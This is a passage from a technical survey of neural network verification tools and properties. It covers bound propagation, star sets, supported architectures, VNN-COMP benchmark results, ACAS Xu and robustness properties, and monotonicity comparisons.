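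Suppose the program starts at $(0.2, 0)$ and changes each input by 0.4 per step in the direction that increases $y$. Both neurons are active there, so $y = 2x_1 = 0.4$ and the first step changes only $x_1$. It reaches $(0.6, 0)$, where $y = 1.2$. The second step reaches $(1, 0)$, where $y = 2$. This exceeds 1.5, so the tool returns sat with the input $(1, 0)$. Another step would leave the square, and the projection would bring the point back to $(1, 0)$.

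The attack can fail even when a counterexample exists. At $(-0.5, 0)$ both neurons are inactive, so small changes to the input have no effect on $y$ and the attack gets stuck. Tools can reduce this risk by starting from several points. On the second question, the attack would also climb to $y = 2$ and stop, but this would prove nothing because the attack cannot rule out a higher value elsewhere.

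Many tools try a search like this before they attempt a proof, since finding a counterexample ends the run. n2v, for example, includes projected gradient descent (PGD).

### Speed and precision

Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications. A GPU can perform many of these at once, so an engine can stack the subproblems of a branch-and-bound search into one large batch. This is a major reason why α,β-CROWN can run searches with millions of subproblems, and why CORA and PyRAT also batch their work. Linear-programming solvers mostly work through one problem at a time on ordinary processors, in steps that are hard to run in parallel. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with Gurobi found a difference of more than 880 times per round.

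Linear programming over a star set is slower than bound propagation but often gives tighter bounds. The linear program applies all the constraints at once, whereas bound propagation uses one lower line per neuron, so the linear program is at least as tight when both methods have the same limits on every neuron. In practice, the limits differ. Wang and colleagues found that β-CROWN generally produces better bounds than typical verifiers based on linear programming if it also optimises the bounds in the hidden layers. The tighter limits on the hidden neurons make up for the simpler treatment of each one.

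Unlike batched bounds, exact star sets fully describe the outputs and every input that breaks the property. They are most practical for networks with few unstable neurons over the input set. Tumlin and colleagues note that solving times also rise with the number of variables in a star, which grows with the size of the network or the source of uncertainty.

At VNN-COMP 2026, nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. NNV had a GPU but used it only for its sampling-based method, which gives probabilistic guarantees. n2v keeps NNV's star sets but sends its linear programs in batches to the open-source solver HiGHS.

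## Which network types the tools can analyse

A tool can verify a network only if it has a sound rule for every operation the network performs. The rule takes a set of possible inputs to the operation and returns a set that contains every possible output. Each rule works for only one kind of set, so a tool that uses star sets cannot use a zonotope rule for max pooling. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* notes that developers may need custom operations for every kind of set and every property of interest.

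Names like "convolutional" and "transformer" are shorthand for lists of operations. Two networks with the same name can differ in one operation, and a tool may accept one network and reject the other.

### Affine layers and max pooling

Affine layers are the easiest to analyse because tools can propagate zonotopes and star sets through them without approximation. These layers include convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across an image, and average pooling.

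Normalisation layers rescale the values inside a network, and some are easier to verify than others. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed averages, so it is affine. Layer normalisation calculates the mean and spread of the current input and divides by the spread, so a tool needs rules for squares, square roots and division.

A residual network adds a layer's input to its output. This addition is also affine, but the tool has to track that both terms depend on the same input. Suppose a layer computes $-x_1$ and the residual connection adds $x_1$, with $x_1$ between $-1$ and 1. A zonotope gives exactly 0 because both terms contain the same variable and cancel. Interval arithmetic treats the terms as unrelated and gives a range of $-2$ to 2.

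A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and applies the same weights at every step. For a fixed number of steps, a tool can unroll it into an ordinary deep network, although approximation errors can build up over the sequence.

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in a small window, and this requires cases. If a layer pools the values $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ from the small network, the result is

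$$\max(z_1, z_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_2 \ge 0,\\ x_1 - x_2 & \text{if } x_2 \le 0. \end{cases}$$

An exact star-set engine makes one copy of the star for each case and finds the true range, $-1$ to 2. An interval engine takes the larger lower limit and the larger upper limit, which gives $-2$ to 2. A window of four pixels has up to four cases, and the cases multiply across windows as ReLU phases do. A tool can also rewrite the operation as $\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ and use its ReLU rule.

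### Softmax and attention

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are harder because they rely on attention. For each position in a sequence, attention computes a score $s_j$ for every position $j$, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and adds up vectors $v_j$ using those weights:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j p_j v_j.$$

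Each attention score is a product of two vectors that depend on the input. A tool therefore needs rules for products of two uncertain values, as well as for exponentials and division.

For a smooth function of one variable, a zonotope engine uses a band with parallel edges, as it does for a ReLU. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes this method in CORA. For $z$ between $-1$ and 1, for example,

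$$1.175z + 0.985 \;\le\; e^z \;\le\; 1.175z + 1.544.$$

The gap between the lines is about 0.56. If the tool splits the range at 0 and fits new lines, the gap shrinks to about 0.08 in the lower half and 0.21 in the upper half. It never reaches zero, however many times the tool splits, whereas a ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split. α,β-CROWN has a component called GenBaB for splitting on general nonlinear functions, but it too can only tighten the approximation of a smooth function.

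A product of two uncertain values also leaves an error. If $a = 3 + e_1$ and $b = 2 + e_2$, with both variables between $-1$ and 1, then

$$ab = 6 + 2e_1 + 3e_2 + e_1 e_2.$$

The last term doesn't fit the form of a zonotope, so a simple rule replaces it with a new variable $e_3$. The computed range becomes 0 to 12, while the true range is 2 to 12.

The softmax weights must also add up to 1, but a crude method does not preserve this constraint. With two scores between $-1$ and 1, each weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88, but a tool that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets an upper limit of about 3.7. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, argue that plain zonotopes are not expressive enough to handle softmax precisely. A richer version adds linear constraints and binary variables, but existing implementations rely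 on mixed-integer programs, which take too long on large models.

### What each tool accepts

A common operation such as max pooling can rule out many tools. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compared eight verifiers from around 2022 with their default settings. Of the five that ran on CPUs, only Marabou supported networks that combine ReLU with max pooling, and it settled 5 of 500 robustness questions about them. All three GPU tools supported these networks, and at least one of the three settled 192 of the questions.

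A tool may also be unable to analyse a network because it cannot load it. ModelVerification.jl must convert an ONNX file into a model for Flux, a Julia machine-learning library, before it can compute any bounds, according to its documentation by Wei and colleagues. Agate, an early-stage entrant at VNN-COMP 2026, could not load operations whose output shape depends on the input.

The table below shows which network types each of the main toolboxes can analyse. "Tested" means the tool has returned unsat for at least one property of such a network in a published test. "Stated" means the tool's developers or other researchers report that it supports the type. A dash means the descriptions used here don't mention the type, though the tool may still accept it. Most entries come from Ladner and colleagues. The entries for NNV's newer features and the other graph entries come from Tumlin and colleagues,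 those for ModelVerification.jl from Wei and colleagues, and Marabou's convolutional entry from König.

| Toolbox | Fully connected | Convolutional | Residual | Recurrent | Transformer | Graph | 3D convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Tested | Tested | Tested | Stated | Tested | – | – |
| NNV | Tested | Tested | Tested | Stated | No | Tested | Tested |
| n2v | Tested | Tested | Tested | – | Tested | – | – |
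| ModelVerification.jl | Stated | Stated | Stated | – | – | – | – |
| Marabou | Tested | Tested | – | – | – | Stated | – |
| NeuralSAT | Tested | Tested | Tested | – | Tested | – | – |
| CORA | Tested | Tested | Tested | – | Stated | Stated | – |
| PyRAT | Tested | Tested | Tested | Stated | Tested | – | – |
| nnenum | Tested | Tested | Partial | – | – | – | – |

Some entries need qualification. Marabou did not enter the 2026 competition, and its current version may accept more network types than the version König used. Its entry for graph networks refers to work that rewrote them as ordinary feed-forward networks. n2v has both sound and probabilistic modes, and Ladner and colleagues don't specify which mode was used for transformers. nnenum's developers report "some support" for residual connections, added in 2026.

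Tumlin and colleagues compare NNV with 15 other tools and claim that it supports the broadest range of architectures. NNV has a tick in all ten rows of their comparison, but there is no row for transformers, which NNV3 cannot yet handle. According to their developers, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both support transformers and recurrent networks, and both tools proved properties of transformers at VNN-COMP 2026. The claim for NNV is stronger for networks that process graphs or video. However, α,β-CROWN's developers say that it supports "general computation graphs", so it might accept some of these networks too if it has a rule for every operation in them.

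### Video and graph networks

VolumeStar is NNV's version of the star set for video and three-dimensional scans. Its centre is a whole video, stored as an array indexed by height, width, colour channel and frame. Each generator is an array of the same shape that describes one way the video can change. A 3D convolution slides its weights across time as well as across the image, and because this operation is affine, applying it to a VolumeStar gives an exact result.

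Tumlin and colleagues tested VolumeStar on a classifier of four-frame videos made from handwritten digits. They let every pixel value change by up to 1/255, 2/255 or 3/255 and checked ten videos at each level. NNV verified seven of the ten at every level, in about 36 seconds on average. The results for the other three were inconclusive because the approximation was too loose.

The method's memory use grows quickly as videos get longer. A four-frame greyscale clip of 28 by 28 pixels has 3,136 values. If every value can vary independently, the star needs 3,136 generators with 3,136 entries each, or nearly 10 million numbers. A 16-frame clip would need about 157 million.

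GraphStar does the same for graph neural networks, whose input is a set of nodes joined by edges. In each layer, every node combines its own values with those of its neighbours. For a fixed graph, this step is often a weighted sum, which GraphStar computes exactly before over-approximating the ReLUs. It stores the graph's connections alongside the sets and can represent uncertainty about both nodes and edges.

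Tumlin and colleagues tested GraphStar on the IEEE-24 system, a standard model of a power grid with 24 connection points, or buses. The networks predict voltages from the power at each bus, replacing a slower numerical calculation. The team used ten grid instances for each of three graph architectures and changed the power values by between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$. They then measured the share of buses at which the voltage provably stayed within its limits. NNV could use the same property and settings for all three architectures. The team presents the study as a feasibility demonstration, and the computation required grows with the size of the graph and the depth of the network, so the study provides little evidence about grids with thousands of buses.

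### What "supported" means in practice

The transformers that tools have verified at VNN-COMP are tiny. The competition's vision transformer benchmark, ViT, contains two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters each, which classify small colour images with about 60 per cent accuracy. One has two layers and splits each image into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and splits it into 16. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the benchmark, replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation.

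Each property allows every pixel value to change by up to 1/255. The designers removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample or a simple bounding method gave a proof, and kept 100 images per network. Even with such small networks, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties within the 100-second limit per property. Vibecheck proved 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned unsat for all 200 instances. Because the designers had removed instances with known counterexamples, a faulty tool that always answered unsat could also get full marks. ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score here is weak evidence that it handles transformers better than α,β-CROWN does.

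VGG-16, an older image classifier, has 138 million parameters, about 1,900 times as many as these transformers. α,β-CROWN nevertheless proved all 18 of the network's properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. One reason is that some of the properties allow changes to only a single pixel, though others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. VGG-16's first layer applies 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, so a change to one pixel reaches at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The rest keep fixed values, which the tool doesn't need to approximate. The time limits were also longer, averaging 20 minutes per property.

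At the other extreme, a benchmark on the stability of a simulated quadrotor uses a network with 275 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the benchmark's properties. PyRAT, which had proved most of the VGG-16 properties, found eight counterexamples and proved nothing, although it had only about 27 seconds per property.

The Relusplitter benchmark contains existing networks rewritten so that more neurons are unstable but every input still gives the same output. This makes verification harder, even though the property being checked is also unchanged. The size of the input set, the number of neurons that are unstable over it, and the types of operation can all affect difficulty more than the number of parameters.

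Memory can still limit the size of network that the tools can analyse. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard versions of bound propagation keep all the weights and relaxation coefficients on one GPU. For VGG-16, linear bounds on just 1,000 hidden neurons could need about 150 million coefficients for the inputs, which is more than the network has weights. They adapted α,β-CROWN's bounding library to split this data between several GPUs, using methods that developers already use to train large models.

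### Networks redesigned for the tools

Developers sometimes change a network so that tools can check it. The NN4Sys benchmark includes learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. The original design is a tree of networks, in which a first-stage network chooses which second-stage network makes the prediction. This choice is a "switch" operation, which tools handle poorly or not at all. A range of inputs can lead to several second-stage networks, and a verifier would have to follow each one.

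The NN4Sys team instead trained one larger network to replace the whole tree. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the benchmark, which also covers networks for estimating the size of database queries and for choosing video quality. For the learned indexes, the proofs apply only to the replacement network and give no guarantee about the original tree.

Another benchmark, TLLVerifyBench, uses networks that split into several parallel paths. Many tools accept only fully connected networks, so its designer combined the paths into one, with zero weights for the missing connections. This preserves the function but increases the parameter count, which reaches 67 million for a network with two inputs. Other benchmark designers have added layers to their networks because the property language could not express what they wanted to check.

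### How far this is from current language models

In safeNLP, the competition's own language benchmark, the tools verify a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. A language model, which the tools do not verify, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier reads a 30-number version of that list.

Some researchers have started to analyse language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests its method on the full 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which has 12 transformer blocks. The goal is to prove that the model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the input. The method starts from the derivatives of the output scores and encloses the remaining error in a zonotope. Computing derivatives for the scores of all 50,257 tokens GPT-2 can choose between would be intractable,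 so the method builds the zonotope for a limited number of them. The tests used 50 samples at each noise level. A successful proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input, and most points in that neighbourhood don't correspond to real text.

Other researchers verify a simplified part of the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a circuit from GPT-2, the components that carry out one task, and replaces parts of it with short programs that a solver can analyse. Each program must exactly match the part it replaces on a stated set of inputs. The paper also removes normalisation and swaps softmax for sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative that avoids exponentials. These changes remove the operations that are hardest to bound, but the resulting proof is about the modified circuit.

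The group behind CORA has also worked on language models. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for fairness certificates, because swapping a word for a synonym can change a model's prediction.

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest current language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. They also produce long answers one token at a time, feeding each chosen token back in as input for the next. A proof about a single next token does not cover this process, and Tumlin and colleagues report that NNV3 cannot yet handle models that generate output this way.

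## Properties of one network over one set of inputs

Even when a tool can bound every operation in a network, someone still has to specify what the network should do. The most common properties involve one network and one set of inputs $X$, and nearly every toolbox can check them. These properties differ mainly in how well $X$ matches the situations the user is worried about.

### Local robustness

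Suppose a classifier gives the image $x_0$ the label $c$, and let $f_k(x)$ be its score for label $k$ on image $x$. The classifier is locally robust at $x_0$ for a distance $\epsilon$ if

$$\max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \epsilon \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \bigwedge_{k \ne c} f_c(x) > f_k(x).$$

The left side measures distance in the maximum norm, so every pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others. The resulting set is often called an $\epsilon$-ball, although it is a box. The right side is a conjunction that requires label $c$ to score higher than every other label. For a classifier with 200 labels, it has 199 conditions.

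Tools treat ties slightly differently. ModelVerification.jl's *Input-Output Specification* defines safe outputs by $f_k(x) - f_c(x) \le 0$, which allows a tie, whereas VNN-COMP counts a tie as a counterexample.

It helps to bound the difference between two scores rather than each score separately. Take the hidden neurons of the small network, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, as the scores of two labels. At the input $(0.5, 0.3)$ they are 0.8 and 0.2, so the first label wins. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, $h_1$ lies between 0.4 and 1.2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.6. These ranges overlap, so they prove nothing. But the first neuron is always active here, and the upper line for the second is $0.75(x_1 - x_2) + 0.15$, which gives

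$$h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; 0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2 - 0.15 \;\ge\; 0.1.$$

The first label therefore wins throughout the ball.

The safe distance varies a lot from one input to another. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network around five arbitrary inputs, at five distances each. Near the first input, they found counterexamples at distances of 0.05 and above, and proved robustness at 0.025. Near the fifth, they proved robustness even at 0.1, though the proof took about four hours. They concluded that users would have to set acceptable distances individually.

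A network can be locally robust around an input it misclassifies, because local robustness is usually defined by the label that the network itself gives to $x_0$, as in *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). For example, the property holds if a network classifies a 70 km/h sign as 30 km/h and does the same for every nearby image. The competition's vision transformers label only about 60 per cent of images correctly, so for roughly four images in ten a tool could prove that the network is robust around a misclassified image. A user can prevent this by using the true label for $c$, which makes a misclassified image its own counterexample.

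Object detectors need a different condition on the outputs. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark based on the YOLO family of detectors, in which the network produces 845 candidate boxes for each image. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. A counterexample therefore has to make every box fail this test, whereas in classification it only has to make one wrong class score higher than the correct one.

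### Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu networks have a property for each of several kinds of encounter between two aircraft. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs:

- $\rho$, the distance to the intruder in feet;
- $\theta$, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians;
- $\psi$, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians;
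- $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$, the two speeds in feet per second.

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen, whereas classifiers usually choose the highest. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory, which has five values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes and were meant to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes.

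Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. In such an encounter, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score:

$$\left.\begin{aligned} 1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10, \\ v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960 \end{aligned}\;\right\} \;\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{clear}} > \min_k y_k.$$

Katz and colleagues proved this for 42 of the 45 networks. VNN-COMP checks all 45, and *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports that the property fails on two of the three they omitted. Those two networks are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 60 or 80 seconds. With that much time left, "clear of conflict" may well be a reasonable advisory.

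Other violations also needed human judgement, because a counterexample proves that the network and the property conflict but not which of them is wrong. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the team later accepted this behaviour because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. Property 8 allows only two advisories after a "weak left" when the vertical separation is large. Its counterexample exposed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

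Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory. Whether a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart also depends on how the aircraft move, so that is a property of the control loop.

### Expected output ranges

For a network that predicts a number, the natural property is an if-then rule:

$$l_i \le x_i \le u_i \text{ for every input } i \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; a \le f(x) \le b.$$

Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark with rules of this kind. Its three convolutional networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component, such as a bearing, from sensor readings over a window of time. An engineer might require that the estimate be short whenever the vibration readings are high throughout the window. Wider input ranges make the rules harder to prove. The benchmark also contains monotonicity properties, which compare two inputs, and robustness properties, in which 2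 to 16 input values vary by 5 to 40 per cent around random points from the test data.

If-then rules can cover much more than the neighbourhood of one recorded input, but someone has to know the right output range. The range is easy to find for the learned indexes in NN4Sys, because the database shows where each record is stored, but finding it for a bearing takes engineering knowledge.

A box of sensor readings also contains sequences that no real component would produce. Because each reading varies independently, the vibration could jump between its lowest and highest permitted values at every time step. A proof has to cover these sequences too, and a counterexample among them may not matter in practice. The ml4acopf benchmark for electricity grids has a similar problem because, according to its designers, its changes to the load on the grid do not exactly match physical laws.

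The permitted output range can itself depend on the input. The LinearizeNN benchmark compares an aircraft-taxiing controller with a simpler linear model, $Ax + b$, and asks whether

$$Ax + b + l \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; Ax + b + u$$

for every input in a region, where $l$ and $u$ set the permitted error. If this holds, engineers can analyse the linear model in place of the network, as long as they allow for the error.

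### Generated images

An image generator has no simple numerical range for a correct output, so the cGAN benchmark uses a second network to evaluate the image. The *generator* takes a requested distance $d$ and four noise values $z$, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The *discriminator* takes the image and returns a score for how real it looks and an estimate of the distance. The benchmark joins the two networks into one, with the image as a hidden layer.

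If $G$ is the generator and $D$ is the discriminator's distance estimate, the property is

$$|d - d_0| \le r,\;\; z \in Z \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; |D(G(d, z)) - d_0| \le r',$$

where $Z$ is a small box of noise values and $r'$ is slightly larger than $r$. The joined network has only five inputs, which makes input splitting practical even though the largest version has 68 million parameters.

The weakness is that the property relies on the discriminator to check the generator's image. If the generator draws the vehicle too close and the discriminator makes a matching error, the property still holds. This is quite possible, because developers train the two networks together. The property also doesn't take the realism score into account, so an image that looks nothing like a road could pass.

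### Occlusion, fog and shadow

*Semantic* perturbations are changes that have meaning in the physical world, such as tape on a road sign, fog or a shadow. An $\epsilon$-ball describes them badly. Guo and colleagues point out that a black patch can change a white pixel from 255 to 0. A ball large enough to include that change lets every pixel take any value, so it contains every possible image, and no classifier that uses more than one label could be robust over it. A ball of the usual size, such as 1/255 of the full range, excludes the patch.

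Fog shifts all the pixels towards one colour, but a ball that includes the foggy image also includes a vast number of images in which neighbouring pixels shift in opposite directions. The tool has to rule out errors on all of them.

One solution is to describe the change by its own parameters. If haze of strength $s$ mixes each pixel with a fog colour $q$, the permitted images are

$$x(s) = (1 - s)\,x_0 + s\,q, \qquad 0 \le s \le p.$$

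The set of inputs depends on a single unknown, $s$. *DeepCert* (2021) models fog this way, with a colour and one bounded strength, and adds the constraints to Marabou.

Guo and colleagues did something similar for occlusion, where the main unknown is the position of the patch. They built a few network layers that take the position and colour as inputs and paint the patch onto a fixed image. They then attached these layers to the classifier and checked the combined network with Marabou. A proof covers every position, including positions between whole pixels. They divided the positions into smaller ranges to speed up the search, and tested the method on six fully connected networks.

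### Blends of given images

ModelVerification.jl offers a more general input set, `ImageConvexHull`. The user supplies images $I_1, \dots, I_m$, and the set contains every blend of them:

$$X = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i I_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\; \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i = 1 \Big\}.$$

Building the input set from example images requires no formula for the perturbation. It also keeps the problem small, because $m$ images give at most $m - 1$ independent directions of change, compared with 3,072 for a ball around a small colour image. The toolbox's zonotope, star-set and CROWN solvers for images accept these sets.

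For the kind of haze described above, a clear image and a foggy one are enough to define the set of inputs, because their blends are exactly the images with haze strengths in between.

Blending represents occlusion less well. Suppose the supplied images are two occluded versions of a row of three white pixels, $(1, 1, 1)$, with one end blacked out in each, giving $(0, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$. An equal blend of the two is $(0.5, 1, 0.5)$, which has grey patches at both ends. The image with a black patch in the middle, $(1, 0, 1)$, is not in the set, because the middle pixel is white in every supplied image. Blending therefore adds semi-transparent patches that may never occur and leaves out solid patches at other positions.

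Wei and colleagues tested occlusion on 100 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel colour images. They placed a black 6 by 6 pixel block at random on each image and used the toolbox's zonotope method to verify two residual networks.

| Network | Parameters | Property holds | Property violated | Unknown | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet2b | 112,000 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 93.51 |
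| ResNet4b | 123,000 | 72 | 28 | 0 | 1,086.40 |

Every instance got a definite answer. ResNet4b withstood more of the occlusions but took almost 12 times as long, which Wei and colleagues attribute to its extra layers and greater robustness. They don't say how many images they blended for each instance. If each set held the original and one occluded version, each proof would cover only one block position, as the block fades from invisible to solid. The block could go in 729 positions, so the other 728 would remain unchecked.

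The same input set has a more practical use in pose estimation, which works out an object's position and orientation from *keypoints* that a network locates in an image. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) reports that ModelVerification.jl proved about 94 per cent of test cases robust. The average time was about 5 minutes for blends of non-overlapping images and 26 minutes for overlapping ones. For changes to the whole image, the method could handle very small variations, of 1 per cent in contrast and 2/255 in brightness.

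A follow-up, *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), compares proofs with ordinary testing. In one setting with the loosest limit on keypoint errors, the new method proved 199 of 200 cases, and testing found no violation in any of them. With the strictest limit, it proved 10 of 97, while 86 passed the tests. The paper attributes the decline to over-approximation, which matters more when the permitted error is small.

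Rain is even harder to capture by blending. *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (2024), which searches for failures by testing rather than proof, describes rain with six parameters: opaqueness, size, density, blur, angle and speed. Blending a dry image with a rainy one changes only how visible the rain is. Changing the rain's angle moves the streaks to different pixels, as moving the block does in the occlusion example. A user could add more rainy images, but the set would still contain only mixtures of the images supplied.

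Camera movement also shifts objects across the image. The MetaRoom benchmark records the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes as the camera moves, and uses the resulting box as the input set. Unlike a blend, this box includes the intermediate views. But it includes every combination of pixel values within those ranges, so it becomes very loose as the movement grows. The benchmark's movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre along one axis or 0.00025 degrees around another.

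A generative model can describe larger changes. In a benchmark from the Marabou team, a generator produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the tool checks a classifier on every image it produces from a small ball of settings. The proof depends on how faithfully the generator reproduces the slant.

### Finding all the violations

A single counterexample is enough to disprove a property, but it gives little idea of how widespread the problem is. Some tools can instead compute the whole set of violations,

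$$U = \{\, x \in X : f(x) \notin Y \,\}.$$

The exact star-set analysis of the small network did this for the property $y \le 1.5$, and the inputs that violate it fill about 14 per cent of the input square. An engineer could use this set to check whether the violations lie in a region that the system never reaches, or to switch to a backup controller when an input falls inside it. Wei and colleagues also mention repairing the network in those regions.

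Like NNV, ModelVerification.jl can enumerate safe and unsafe regions, using either exact or approximate methods. An approximate unsafe region that is too large includes some harmless inputs, while one that is too small misses violations, so inputs outside it may still be unsafe.

Enumeration takes more work because the tool has to continue past the first violation. Exact methods that go through the network layer by layer have to finish the whole calculation even for a yes-or-no question. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching* instead explores the network's linear pieces one at a time, so it can stop early if the user needs only one counterexample. On the two ACAS Xu networks that violate property 3, it took 0.01 seconds, compared with 5 to 7 seconds for the fastest existing exact method. On two networks that satisfy the property, it had no violation to stop at and took about twice as long as that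 exact method.

### Who chooses the input set

Every result above depends on an input set that a person chose. In a note included by Ladner and colleagues, the designers of the cersyve benchmark say that most existing benchmarks cover only small neighbourhoods of data samples or part of the possible states. The cersyve properties cover the entire bounded state space of a control task, which is possible because the tasks have only two to six state variables and a box can contain all their permitted values. Nobody can write down a comparable set of all the images a car's camera might record.

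Choosing input ranges takes judgement even when a network has only five inputs. In ACAS Xu property 3, the two aircraft start at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,900 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from passing each other. That is too late for a turn of 3 degrees per second to make much difference. An engineer who wants assurance about earlier warnings has to write another property with larger distances. No toolbox will detect that this property is missing, because a verifier checks only the input set it is given.

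## Properties that compare inputs, networks or weights

The properties covered so far apply to each run of a network separately and require every permitted input to lead to a safe output. Others compare two runs. For example, an engineer may want a bearing's estimated remaining life never to rise when a vibration reading rises, or a compressed network to give almost the same answers as the original. A counterexample to either requirement consists of two runs, so the property has to state how the runs are related and how their outputs must compare.

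### Two runs of the small network

In the small network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ never falls when $x_1$ rises and $x_2$ stays the same. Stated as a property, $y' - y \ge 0$ whenever the second run uses the inputs $x_1' = x_1 + d$ and $x_2' = x_2$, with $d \ge 0$ and both runs inside the square.

Bounding each run separately cannot prove this, because the bounds don't preserve the relation between the two inputs. Interval bounds put both $y$ and $y'$ between 0 and 4, so the difference could be as low as $-4$. Even the exact range of each run, $[0, 2]$, allows $y = 2$ together with $y' = 0$. That pair would require $x_1 = 1$ in one run and $x_1' \le 0$ in the other, which contradicts $x_1' \ge x_1$.

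A tool can keep the link by following the difference through the network. The graph of a ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so if its input rises by $d$, its output rises by between 0 and $d$. Both neurons' inputs rise by exactly $d$ here, so

$$0 \le h_1' - h_1 \le d, \qquad 0 \le h_2' - h_2 \le d, \qquad 0 \le y' - y \le 2d.$$

This proves the property without a single case split.

A tool without a rule for differences can treat the two copies as one larger network, with inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $d$ and output $y' - y$. Even with shared inputs and the best slopes, linear bounds on this network still give a lower limit of $-2$ because they approximate each ReLU separately. Branch and bound removes this error by splitting each ReLU into its active and inactive phases. Each neuron's input is at least as large in the second run as in the first, so the neuron cannot switch from active to inactive. That leaves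 three combinations of phases per neuron and at most nine in total, and the difference is non-negative in all of them.

| Method | Lowest value allowed for $y' - y$ |
|---|---|
| Intervals for each run | $-4$ |
| Linear bounds for each run | $-3$ |
| Exact range of each run | $-2$ |
| Linear bounds on both runs together | $-2$ |
| Both runs together, with case splits | 0 |
| Bounds on the difference at each neuron | 0 |

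Joining two copies doubles the number of neurons, which can square the number of phase combinations. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) add in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that merging the network files by hand prevents the solver from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the file it checks is not the one the developer will deploy. The new version of the property language lets a user name several networks in one query and declare that two of them are identical or have the same structure.

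### Monotonicity and global robustness

The property of the small network is an example of *monotonicity*. A network $f$ is monotonic in input $i$ over a set $X$ if, for all $x$ and $x'$ in $X$,

$$x_i \le x_i', \quad x_j = x_j' \text{ for all } j \ne i \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f(x) \le f(x').$$

For a quantity that should fall as the input rises, the last inequality points the other way.

A network's task often implies that its output should be monotonic. For example, the NN4Sys benchmark includes networks that estimate how many records a database query will return. Widening a query's range cannot reduce the number of matching records, so it should not lower the estimate. An engineer can require this without knowing the correct estimate for any query.

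The Collins Aerospace benchmark uses a local version. Ladner and colleagues describe properties in which sensor readings shift by 5 to 20 per cent from a given point. If one of the two inputs is fixed, the tool can compute the network's output for that input and use it as a limit on the output for the other. This turns the comparison into an ordinary output-range property, but the proof covers only shifts from that point.

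A tool can also prove that a ReLU network is monotonic in $x_i$ by bounding its slope in that direction, using a single copy of the network. The network is piecewise linear, so it is monotonic in $x_i$ if that slope is never negative. In the small network, the slope in $x_1$ equals the number of active neurons, which is 0, 1 or 2. Loose bounds, however, may include negative slopes that never occur.

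*Global robustness* extends local robustness from one chosen input to all pairs of nearby inputs:

$$x, x' \in X, \quad \max_i |x_i - x_i'| \le \epsilon \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; |f(x) - f(x')| \le \delta.$$

A proof therefore also covers inputs that nobody has collected.

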